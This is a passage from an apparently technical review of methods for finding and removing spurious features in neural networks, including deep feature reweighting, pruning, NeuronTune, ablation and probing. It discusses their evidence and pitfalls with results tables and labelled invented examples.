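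The most likely reason is that the remaining neurons also carry information about the patch. A neuron with a score of 0.5 is not switched off, but it can still respond strongly to a patch. Le and colleagues conclude that they could not find a complete set of neurons that encode the cue, even with labels and masks for it.

### Deep feature reweighting

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) keeps all the neurons and changes how the last layer combines them. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed it in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* after finding that networks often learn core features well even when they rely on spurious ones.

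They trained ResNet-50 networks on versions of Waterbirds and tested them on the usual images and on birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training images | Usual test images | Grey background |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backgrounds match in 50% of images | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Backgrounds match in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Backgrounds match in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
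| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Without the background, even the network that had never seen a mismatched bird did almost as well as one trained only on birds. It had learned to recognise the birds, but the background could override that recognition.

DFR therefore freezes every layer but the last and fits a new last layer by logistic regression. The data for this step contain equal numbers of images from each group, so the background no longer predicts the label. Someone has to label the cue in these images, but this step needs far fewer images than training a whole network. O'Mahony and colleagues' MID also retrains only the last layer, but selects its images by their logits.

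Le and colleagues applied DFR to a ResNet-18 and to a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, and compared the neuron spurious scores before and after.

| Network and data | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Mean score, before | Mean score, after | Last-layer weights removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, ISIC | 37% | 71% | 0.40 | 0.39 | 80% |
| ResNet-18, Waterbirds | 46% | 82% | 0.45 | 0.42 | 52% |
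| ViT-B/16, ISIC | 16% | 76% | 0.23 | 0.26 | 89% |
| ViT-B/16, Waterbirds | 66% | 86% | 0.14 | 0.14 | 37% |

On ISIC, DFR nearly doubled the ResNet's worst-group accuracy, although average accuracy fell from 85% to 79%. DFR doesn't alter the neurons, so any change in the mean score depends only on which neurons it keeps. The score hardly changed, which means that DFR did not single out patch neurons for removal. Le and colleagues conclude that DFR works by recombining neurons, without eliminating the spurious features.

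However, the mean score counts every remaining neuron equally, whatever the size or sign of its weight. A last layer can keep a patch neuron and use it to cancel the patch. As an invented example, suppose neuron A responds to both lesion and patch, and neuron B responds only to the patch:

malignancy score = A − B = (lesion + patch) − patch = lesion

This classifier ignores the patch, even though neuron B has a spurious score of 1. Removing B because of its high score would leave the classifier with only A, and the patch would start to affect the prediction. Neuron B is a suppressor, like the corner of the X-ray in the earlier lung example. A high spurious score is therefore not enough reason to remove a neuron.

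### Mixed neurons after retraining

Neurons like A exist in trained networks. The same researchers had examined DFR on ISIC two years earlier, in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023). They found neurons that responded only to patches or other irrelevant areas, neurons that responded only to lesions, and mixed neurons. One mixed neuron responded to the centre of the lesion when there was no patch, and to the patch when there was one.

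DFR set 96% of the last-layer weights to zero on ISIC. It switched off some patch-only neurons but kept some mixed ones. On some patched images, the heatmap for the whole prediction still highlighted the patch, although less strongly than the lesion. The researchers caution that the heatmaps may be inaccurate.

The accuracies from this experiment, which used a ResNet-50, also suggest that patches still mattered.

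| Group | Before DFR | After DFR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

After retraining, the network recognised malignant lesions much better with a patch than without one. If it had ignored patches, the two figures should have been similar. This may be because the patches on malignant images were artificial in both retraining and testing, and the new last layer learned to treat signs of pasting as evidence of malignancy. If so, balancing the groups replaced one spurious feature with another, even though accuracy was above 77% in every group measured.

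DFR also depends on the penultimate layer containing the core features. Kirichenko and colleagues found an exception in images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, the network did not learn to tell cars from trucks well enough for a new last layer to do so. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) reports that networks sometimes learn key attributes but discard them before the last layer. Retraining a classifier on selected features from all layers significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

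### PruSC

Pruning removes connections throughout a network, so it can change what the neurons in the penultimate layer respond to. *Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) introduces PruSC ("Pruning Spurious Correlations"), a pruning method that does not need labels for the spurious feature. It relies on the observation that images with the same spurious feature tend to have similar activations. When the researchers sorted CelebA images into eight clusters by their penultimate-layer activations, about 97% of images matched the majority gender of their cluster, although the network was trained only to classify hair colour.

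PruSC has three steps:

1. Cluster the training images by their activations, and select a subset with equal numbers from each class. The subset includes images that ended up in a cluster dominated by another class, since these probably lack the usual cue.
2. Freeze all the weights and learn which ones to keep. Training rewards correct predictions and a small number of remaining weights. It also rewards similar activations for images of the same class from different clusters, and dissimilar activations for images within one cluster.
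3. Fine-tune the remaining weights on the same subset.

The second step is meant to break up the clusters that the spurious feature creates. For example, if blond men and blond women are in different clusters, the training brings the two groups closer together.

PruSC raised the ISIC network's worst-group accuracy from 37% to 73%, about the same as DFR. But it also lowered the mean spurious score from 0.40 to 0.18, whereas DFR had left it almost unchanged. Two networks can therefore have similar worst-group accuracy even if their neurons respond to the patch to very different degrees. The fall in the score may be somewhat exaggerated, because PruSC removed 48% of the whole network and 65% of the last layer. This may have silenced some neurons, and a neuron with an empty heatmap also scores zero.

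Pruning alone did not produce the improvement in accuracy. On CelebA, the researchers tested the parts of the method separately:

| Version | Worst-group accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Pruning that breaks up clusters, no fine-tuning | 43.7% |
| Ordinary pruning, then fine-tuning | 41.8% |
| Fine-tuning without pruning | 78.9% |
| Pruning that breaks up clusters, then fine-tuning | 89.6% |

The pruned network's worst-group accuracy improved only after fine-tuning, so someone who tested it right after pruning would have concluded that the method had failed.

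### Removing a component for patches

In the ISIC network, Le and colleagues also looked for a set of connections responsible for processing the patch. They froze the weights and learned which to keep, using training data with no patched benign lesions. Connections that only process patches should then be unnecessary. In another run, they left out the unpatched benign lesions instead.

| Group | Original | Trained mask without patched benign images | Trained mask without unpatched benign images |
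| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benign, no patch | 92% | 93% | 18% |
| Benign, patch | 99% | 93% | 99% |
| Malignant, no patch | 57% | 49% | 87% |
| Malignant, patch | 37% | 45% | 62% |

(For the two benign groups in the middle column, the paper's text gives 99% and its chart gives 93%.)

In the first run, the gap between malignant lesions with and without a patch shrank from 20 points to 4. This is much better evidence of reduced reliance on the patch than removing single neurons did provide. But accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch fell from 57% to 49%. Le and colleagues infer that the removed connections also carried information needed to recognise malignant lesions.

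Another explanation is that the network had treated the absence of a patch as evidence of malignancy, as Hesse and colleagues found in their ISIC experiment. Removing the patch component would remove this evidence too, so the eight-point loss would come from removing the spurious feature rather than from damaging a core feature. The accuracies fit both explanations.

Le and colleagues interpret the second run as removing a component for benign lesions. But in that run's data, every benign lesion had a patch and no malignant one did, so training may have kept the connections that rely most on the patch. Consistent with this, the accuracy gap between patched and unpatched benign lesions grew from 7 points to 81.

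### Low scores in vision transformers

On ISIC, ViT-B/16 had a worst-group accuracy of 16%, compared with 37% for ResNet-18, even though its lower mean spurious score (0.23 versus 0.40) would suggest that it relies less on patches.

Le and colleagues attribute the low scores to attention, which a transformer uses to combine information from all parts of an image. A single neuron's response can then reflect both the lesion and the calibration patch, and its heatmap tends to be spread out. They also saw this mixing inside the network. In one layer, 4 of the 12 attention heads (units that each combine information separately) drew on the calibration patch when processing part of the lesion.

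Spread-out heatmaps are probably not the whole explanation. On Waterbirds, the mask covers the background, which usually fills much of the picture, so a spread-out heatmap should score fairly high, but the mean score was only 0.14. GradCAM may also be less informative for transformers because their penultimate neurons, unlike those in a ResNet, are not each the average of a single map.

*Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) found a similar difference without relying on the score alone. The researchers ranked neurons by how much they responded to the background and trained linear classifiers on those that responded least. With a ResNet-50, keeping only the best 50 neurons significantly improved worst-group accuracy. With DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, the same procedure made results worse, which the researchers attribute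 to its neurons being neither purely spurious nor purely core. DFR still worked on ViT-B/16, so combinations of neurons carried the information even though single neurons did not separate it.

### NeuronTune

NeuronTune selects neurons without masks or labels for the cue. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, compare a neuron's activations on images the network gets wrong and images it gets right:

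spuriousness of neuron *i* for class *y* = median activation on misclassified images of *y* − median activation on correctly classified images of *y*

If the difference between the medians is above zero for any class, NeuronTune sets the neuron to zero for all classes and retrains the last layer on equal numbers of examples from each class. In practice, the method ignores the sign of the activations. It repeats selection and retraining, and keeps the version in which these differences are largest overall.

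In an invented bird classifier, the medians might be as follows:

| Neuron responds to | Waterbirds: wrong − right | Landbirds: wrong − right | Removed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Water | 0.2 − 2.0 = −1.8 | 1.9 − 0.2 = +1.7 | Yes |
| Trees | 1.5 − 0.3 = +1.2 | 0.2 − 1.6 = −1.4 | Yes |
| Webbed feet | 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2 | 0 − 0 = 0 | No |

Most misclassified waterbirds are pictured on land, which activates the tree neuron, and most misclassified landbirds are pictured on water, which activates the water neuron. The rule therefore flags both background neurons and keeps the one for feet.

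This works only if the cue causes most of the errors. If most misclassified landbirds instead had feet that looked webbed, the feet neuron would have a positive difference for landbirds, and NeuronTune would remove a core feature. The comparison also requires enough errors.

Zheng and colleagues justify the rule mathematically for a simplified linear network. They assume that the spurious feature agrees with the label in more than three quarters of the training examples and is much less noisy than the core feature. To prove that NeuronTune improves the network, they also assume that each neuron responds about equally to both features.

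The proof contains a surprising result, which is that NeuronTune leaves the weight on the spurious feature unchanged and increases only the weight on the core feature. Suppose the spurious feature agrees with the label 95% of the time and has negligible noise. By their formulas, ordinary training gives the core feature a weight of 0.1 and the spurious one a weight of 0.9. After NeuronTune, both weights are about 0.9. For a typical example with the correct answer at +1, the output changes as follows:

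| Example | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both features agree with the label | 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0 | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 |
| Spurious feature disagrees | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |

When the cue and the core feature indicate different answers, the network goes from favoring the wrong answer to favoring neither. Even in theory, then, the method reduces the cue's influence only relative to that of the core feature.

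### How much the selection helps

Zheng and colleagues tested NeuronTune on four image data sets and two text data sets. In MultiNLI, which contains sentence pairs for natural language inference, the cue is negation. In CivilComments, which contains internet comments labelled as toxic or not, the cue is the mention of a demographic group. The table gives worst-group accuracy on these two data sets and on Waterbirds and CelebA. The last three columns give results with the last layer retrained on the training data.

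| Data set | Original network | Retraining only | Neurons selected on training data | Neurons selected on validation data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 82.7% | 78.0% | 92.2% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 53.9% | 58.5% | 83.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 63.4% | 42.0% | 72.1% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 81.5% | 80.0% | 82.4% |

The last column shows results for the standard version of NeuronTune. Removing neurons made a large difference on CelebA, where retraining alone helped little. On CivilComments, nearly all the improvement came from retraining with balanced classes, and removing neurons added less than one point. Average accuracy fell on all four of these data sets, for example from 95.6% to 92.0% on CelebA.

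Selection worked much worse on the training data. Zheng and colleagues suggest the network may have memorised patterns in that data. A network that has memorised its rare examples makes few revealing mistakes on them, so the method needs new data.

The validation set further complicates the Waterbirds result because it shows each type of bird equally often on both backgrounds. NeuronTune doesn't read the background labels, but building the set required them. Le and colleagues point out in *Out of Spuriousity* that this gives an advantage to any method that uses the validation set. They cite a result of 92.6% from simply retraining the last layer on validation images with balanced classes. NeuronTune reached 92.5% when it used half of the validation images for selection and half for retraining.

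CelebA is therefore a better test. Its official training and test sets have the same mix of groups, and the validation set presumably does too. NeuronTune's improvement on CelebA suggests that selecting neurons by their errors can work without a specially balanced data set.

*Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) also uses held-out data to decide what to remove. The method ranks the neurons in each layer by Integrated Gradients and tries removing the top 5% to 40%. This improves performance in some layers but hurts it in others, where the high-ranking neurons are essential, so a high attribution score alone doesn't show whether a neuron should be removed. The held-out data must include some examples where the spurious correlation doesn't hold. Otherwise the spurious cue would still predict the label, and removing it would appear to hurt performance.

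### What an ablation proves

If removing a neuron changes a prediction, the network was using that neuron for the prediction. This is stronger evidence than a heatmap or a set of top images, but it does not show what the neuron represents. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025), setting two neurons to zero changed training accuracy on a minority group by up to 11.96 percentage points. The researchers interpret such neurons as helping the network memorise individual examples. If removing a neuron lowers accuracy on waterbirds on land, that neuron could therefore have been detecting birds or helping the network remember a few particular photographs.

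If switching off a neuron doesn't change the prediction, the neuron may still carry the cue, because other neurons can compensate. Suppose a landbird stands in front of a lake. Two water neurons each add 3 to the "waterbird" logit, and a beak neuron adds 2 to the "landbird" logit. Removing either water neuron leaves "waterbird" ahead 3 to 2, so the prediction stays wrong until both are removed. An experimenter who tested one neuron at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Similar redundancy may explain why removing the highest-scoring neurons had little effect on ISIC.

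The network can also compensate during retraining. When Zheng and colleagues weakened the selected neurons on CelebA by multiplying their activations by 0.2, worst-group accuracy was 71.5%, compared with 73.0% for no weakening and 87.3% for complete removal. A last layer can undo the weakening by making the corresponding weights five times as large.

Ablation can also put a network into a state that no real image produces. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 4 on land and 5 on water, with a weight of 1 towards "waterbird". Only the difference of 1 carries information about the background, but setting the neuron to zero lowers the "waterbird" logit by 4 or 5 on every image. The network might then classify many waterbirds as "landbirds" just because the balance between the classes has shifted. Replacing the activation with its average of 4.5 removes the information without shifting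 the balance. But if neurons normally vary together, fixing several of them at their averages can still produce an unusual combination of activations. The same problems affect ablations of sparse autoencoder features.

Better group accuracy after an ablation does not show that the cue is gone. In *Out of Spuriousity*, Le and colleagues also tested DCWP, an earlier pruning method, on CelebA. It raised worst-group accuracy from 49.7% to 73.2%, but images still formed clusters by gender in the penultimate layer. The clusters don't show how much the pruned network's predictions depended on gender. Measuring dependence on a cue requires changing only that cue, for instance by showing each bird on both land and water and counting how many predictions change.

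## Probing finds what is encoded, which may not be used

To look for a suspected cue inside a network, one can train a probe on inputs labelled for the cue. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations:

score = sum over neurons *j* of (weight *j* × activation *j*) + constant

A linear probe computes a score from a weighted sum of neuron activations and predicts that the property is present if the score is above zero. A sparse probe uses the same formula with only a few neurons. Its training usually includes a penalty on absolute weights, like the one in Wong and colleagues' sparse decision layers, which makes most weights exactly zero. Researchers often describe the neurons with nonzero weights as encoding the property.

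### A sentiment probe that reads length

In this invented example, a researcher wants to know whether a network encodes the sentiment of product reviews. One neuron tracks sentiment and another tracks length. In the researcher's sample, every positive review is long and every negative review is short. Training gives the length neuron twice the weight of the sentiment neuron, because its activations are twice as large:

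score = sentiment + 2 × length

| Review | Sentiment neuron | Length neuron | Score | Probe's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long, positive (in the sample) | +1 | +2 | +5 | Positive |
| Short, negative (in the sample) | −1 | −2 | −5 | Negative |
| Short, positive (new) | +1 | −2 | −3 | Negative |
| Long, negative (new) | −1 | +2 | +3 | Positive |

The probe classifies every review in the sample correctly but misclassifies both new ones. Testing it on held-out reviews from the sample would not reveal the problem, because those reviews have the same correlation. The probe would be just as accurate on the sample if the network had no sentiment neuron, so its accuracy there does not even show that the network encodes sentiment.

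A probe can correctly detect information that a network encodes but does not use. For example, a network that sorts reviews by product type might have a neuron that tracks review length but give it a weight of zero. A probe for length would still be perfectly accurate.

### Control tasks

A probe may also succeed by memorising. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured this with ELMo, a language model that represents each word in a sentence as a list of numbers. The probes used these numbers to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had. The control task instead gave each distinct word a random tag, which stayed the same for every occurrence of that word. Grammar doesn't predict these tags, so a probe has to memorise them word by word.

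selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer barely improved accuracy on the real task but made the probe much better at memorising. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 points vs 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the identity of each word is easier to read from the first layer.

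*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe alone. Its method scored 74.48% on such a control task, which would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The objection seems fair because each random tag depends only on the word, so a representation that identifies the word contains the information needed to look up the tag.

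A bigger limitation for spurious correlations is that control tasks detect memorisation but not correlated cues. With random labels for a large number of reviews, a sentiment probe with two neurons would be right about half the time. Its selectivity would therefore be close to 50 points, even though it mostly relies on length. This is a counterexample to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey that treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

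A control for a particular cue has to be designed around that cue. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well from a state's position alone. One of the controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but breaks the link with anything else. All 50 of the main probes did better than their shuffled controls, with an average AUC advantage of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so the probes were using more than position.

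The same control would reveal the confound in the sentiment probe. All the long reviews in the sample are positive and all the short ones are negative, so shuffling the sentiment labels among reviews of equal length would change nothing. The control probe would be as accurate as the real one, so the selectivity would be zero.

### Probing for a property that cannot help

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode properties that are useless for their task. For the task of natural language inference, they trained some networks only on sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense could not help to predict the answer. Other networks learned from the same number of ordinary pairs. They then probed both for tense, and repeated the experiment for whether the subject or object was singular or plural. The results for one type of network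 were as follows, where guessing would score 50%:

| Property | Ordinary training pairs | Property held constant in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

The probes were almost equally accurate whether or not the property could have helped with the task. Much of the information came from the word embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing individual words. The networks had reused these from earlier training on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, accuracy for tense dropped to 63.8% and 63.1%.

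Networks can also encode an irrelevant property without inherited embeddings. In a synthetic task, a network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a "c" after the first letter in a random half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, although the letter had nothing to do with the answer. Smaller networks encoded it less well, perhaps because they had less room for irrelevant information.

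Ravichander and colleagues point out that a failed probe can be more informative than a successful one. If a property cannot be read from the activations, the network can't be using it at that point. This holds only if the probe is suitable, because a linear probe can miss information that a more complex one would find.

### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tests whether a network uses a property by removing the property from the activations and measuring how much worse the network performs. The method trains a linear probe for the property, then projects the activations so that they no longer vary along the probe's direction. It repeats this with new probes until none does better than always guessing the most common answer.

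They applied the method to the last layer of BERT. Before the removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, which was easy because the input included those words. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common answer | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | Same number of random directions removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
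| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes easily detected where phrases start and end, but removing this information did not make word prediction worse. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much removing a property affected word prediction (rank correlation of about 0.09). Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the phrase boundary result shows that a property can be easy to probe and unimportant for the prediction.

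Whether a model uses the information it encodes may also depend on the task. When BERT predicted hidden words, removing information about phrase endings lowered its accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. BERT may therefore rely slightly on information about phrase endings when it cannot see the word.

Elazar and colleagues also tested whether the removal was specific to the property, which a comparison with random directions does not show. They gave the network the correct labels for the removed property and retrained the layer that predicts words. For the 45 part-of-speech tags, accuracy recovered from 12.3% to 92.7%, which suggests that the loss of the tags could account for most of the lost accuracy. For grammatical relations, it recovered only to 73.8%, so the procedure had removed other information as well. This is unsurprising because the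 procedure had removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations.

### When removing a property creates a dependence on it

Amnesic probing requires a probe that reads the right property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may use a correlated feature even when the right one is enough for perfect accuracy.

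Adding two types of strongly worded review to the sentiment example illustrates this. Short positive reviews have activations of +5 for sentiment and −2 for length, and long negative reviews have −5 and +2. If all four types are equally common, length no longer predicts sentiment overall, and the sentiment neuron alone classifies every review correctly. But many training methods favour the boundary farthest from the nearest examples. With the sentiment neuron alone, the mildly worded reviews are only 1 unit from the boundary. If the probe weights both neurons equally, all the reviews are about 2.1 units away. A probe trained this way therefore still uses length, because length matches sentiment in the reviews that are hardest to classify.

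Now suppose that the network's task is to pick out long reviews, and that it uses only the length neuron. Projecting out the probe's direction changes this neuron's activation as follows:

new length activation = (length − sentiment) / 2

Suppose two reviews both have a length activation of +2 before the removal. One has a sentiment activation of +3, so the removal changes its length activation to −0.5, and the network classifies it as short. The other has a sentiment activation of −3, so its length activation becomes +2.5, and the network still classifies it as long. The network's answers now depend on sentiment only because of the removal, but someone using amnesic probing would interpret the resulting drop in accuracy as evidence that the network had already been using sentiment.

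Kumar and colleagues found the same effect in experiments. One network had to detect whether a sentence contained a number word such as "fifteen", with sentence length as the spurious feature. They trained it on sentences of constant length, so that it did not rely on length, and then applied the removal method with probes for length. Accuracy eventually fell to 50%, no better than guessing. In the case where length agreed with the label in 80% of the data used for the probes, changing a sentence's length when accuracy had just begun to drop changed the predicted probability by about 25%, more than before the removal. Stopping at that point would have left the network relying more on length.

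Results on real text were similar. Using sentence pairs from MultiNLI, the researchers took a network that did not use negation words and removed its information about whether they were present. Its accuracy fell to chance unless negation and the label were unrelated in the data.

Removing random directions would probably not have exposed these errors, since random directions usually damage the relevant features less than the probe's directions do. A better check is to give the model the labels for the removed property. If that property is length, and length agrees with the correct answer 80% of the time, knowing the length can restore accuracy only to about 80%, which would show that the removal had destroyed something else.

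Kumar and colleagues propose a measure of how much a classifier depends on a correlated feature. It uses only the examples in which the usual correlation is broken:

spuriousness = |1 − accuracy on these examples / accuracy of a clean classifier on the same examples|

The clean classifier learns from data in which the correlated feature is constant. In the first version of the sentiment example, the probe gets every mismatched review wrong and the clean classifier gets them all right, so the score is 1. Like worst-group accuracy, the measure requires labels for the correlated feature.

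### Ranking neurons by probe weight

Researchers often rank neurons by the size of their weights in a linear probe, then test the ranking by training the same probe on only the top neurons. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showed that this test doesn't separate the quality of the ranking from the quality of the probe. They compared rankings of neurons in multilingual BERT for grammatical attributes such as tense and gender, across 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. In some cases, one type of probe was more accurate with the lowest-ranked neurons than another type was with its own highest-ranked neurons.

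They also proposed a way to rank neurons without a probe. For an attribute with two values, it ranks each neuron by the difference between its average activations for the two values. To test whether BERT uses the top neurons, they shifted these neurons' activations from the average for one value towards the average for the other. A successful shift changes only the attribute, for example by turning "makes" into "made". For the last of the three layers they tested, the table shows how often shifts succeeded at the point where shifting more neurons no longer helped much.

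| Attribute | Ranked by probe weight | Ranked by difference in averages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English tense | 51% (60 neurons) | 46% (30 neurons) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150 neurons) | 40% (80 neurons) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130 neurons) | 35% (60 neurons) |

Ranking neurons by the simple difference usually found ones with more effect on the output, although intervening on them also changed more unrelated properties of the words. In another multilingual model, the two rankings were about equally good.

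How the researchers changed the neurons mattered even more. Shifting the top 50 neurons for Spanish gender in an early layer changed the gender and nothing else in 37% of predictions. Setting the same neurons to zero (ablation) never did this and caused errors in only 1% of predictions. Someone who tried only ablation would have concluded that BERT did not use these neurons.

Neither ranking solves the problem of correlated cues. In the original sentiment sample, the averages for positive and negative reviews differ by 2 on the sentiment neuron and by 4 on the length neuron, so both methods would rank the length neuron first.

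### Colour in pictures of clothing

In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) propose probing something other than activations. They trained small convolutional networks on FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing images, after colouring each image in one of ten colours. The correlation between colour and clothing type had six levels, from random colours to a different colour for each type, and they trained five networks at each level. They then used linear probes to predict the colour.

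From the activations, the probes could read the colour even when it was random and so of no use for the task. The researchers also trained probes on "centroids", which describe how the rest of the network responds to small changes in the activations:

entry *j* of the centroid = sum over outputs *k* of (gradient of output *k* with respect to activation *j*)

Here the probes could decode the colour only to the extent that it was relevant to the label. Walker and colleagues conclude that centroids filter out spurious features. By "spurious" they mean encoded but unused, so a colour that perfectly predicts the label does not count. It would count under the definition based on what the label means, because colour is not part of what makes something a coat. Under that definition, being able to decode colour from the centroids would be a warning that the network has learned a shortcut.

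This is promising because it addresses use as well as encoding, but the evidence for colour comes from one artificial data set. The method also can't work on a ResNet-50's penultimate layer. The logits are weighted sums of that layer's activations, so the gradients are the weights, and every image has the same centroid. A probe would find no colour even in a network that classified by colour alone. The experiment avoided this problem because its networks had two more layers after the probed activations.

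### Probes for truth and hallucination

In another experiment, Walker and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's centroids and activations to distinguish text to which the model assigns high probability from text to which it assigns low probability. None of this text was factual, but they tested the probes on true and false statements. The centroid probes transferred better than the activation probes, which the researchers interpret as evidence that centroids capture the act of producing a true statement. Another explanation is that true statements also tend to be likely text. A "truth" probe trained on ordinary facts has the same ambiguity, and resolving it would require true statements that sound unlikely and false ones that sound likely.

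Gao and colleagues reported in 2025 that a very small set of neurons in language models can be used to detect hallucinations (false or unsupported answers) and also influences them. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) examined this claim in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it, MedGemma 4B. They asked each model questions from TriviaQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open (questions from web users). They asked each question ten times and kept only questions for which all ten answers were right or all ten were wrong. They then trained a sparse probe to distinguish the two groups from the contributions of 348,160 neurons.

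For Gemma, the probe selected between four and nine neurons and reached an AUC of 0.974 on BioASQ, 0.811 on TriviaQA and 0.628 on NQ-Open. The neurons helped predict wrong answers, but Cavus and colleagues also wanted to know whether these neurons were special. A sparse probe can choose arbitrarily among correlated neurons. If two neurons have identical activations, weights of 1 and 0 give the same predictions and the same penalty on absolute weights as weights of 0.5 and 0.5. A penalty on squared weights is lower for the even split, because 0.25 + 0.25 is less than 1.

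They ran five checks, three of which tested the selection within each data set. (The TriviaQA figures are from a second run, which selected ten neurons.)

| Check | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selected neurons with a correlation above 0.7 to an unselected one | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Average overlap between selections from resampled data (1 = identical) | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
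| Selected neurons that also rank highest with a penalty on squared weights | 10% | 25% | 0% |

Most of the selected neurons had close substitutes, and changing the sample or penalty often changed which neurons were selected. The fourth check changed the neurons' activations and compared the effect with that of changing random neurons from the same layers. The table gives the share of correct answers.

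| Model and questions | Unchanged | Selected neurons set to zero | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma, BioASQ | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Cavus and colleagues overstate their evidence that the selected neurons have a significant causal effect beyond that of random ones. Their significance test compared the model with the selected neurons zeroed to the unchanged model, not to the model with random neurons zeroed, and on TriviaQA the random neurons accounted for more than half of the drop in accuracy. Accuracy fell whether they zeroed the selected neurons or doubled them. If these neurons caused hallucination, one would expect zeroing them to raise accuracy. Both changes may simply have damaged the model, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not test its general abilities.

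In the last check, they compared the selected neurons across data sets and models. In Gemma, TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, far more than chance would predict, but BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. They also tested each probe on the other data sets. The BioASQ probe had an AUC of 0.969 on its own data in this run, but 0.626 on TriviaQA and 0.646 on NQ-Open. The TriviaQA probe scored 0.868 on BioASQ, higher than on its own data.

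The BioASQ probe had evidently learned something specific to BioASQ. It may have recognised types of question that Gemma tends to get wrong. The researchers kept only questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, so whether an answer was a hallucination depended entirely on the question. A probe could therefore predict hallucinations from the question's topic or wording alone. Testing this would require right and wrong answers to the same question, which the selection excluded.

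### Controls for a probe of a suspected cue

Suppose someone suspects that a bird classifier relies on water and trains a probe to detect water backgrounds. On the Waterbirds training set, the probe could be right 95% of the time even if the network encoded only the type of bird. The probe needs training and test images in which each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so that predicting the background from the type of bird would be right only 50% of the time.

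Researchers should also run the same probe on an untrained network and on one trained with balanced backgrounds. If it detects water equally well in both of these and the biased network, its accuracy doesn't show whether the biased training made the network rely on water. To identify particular neurons, researchers also need to repeat the selection on resampled images and look for unselected neurons that behave like the selected ones. If the selection keeps changing, the evidence supports at most a claim about a group of neurons.

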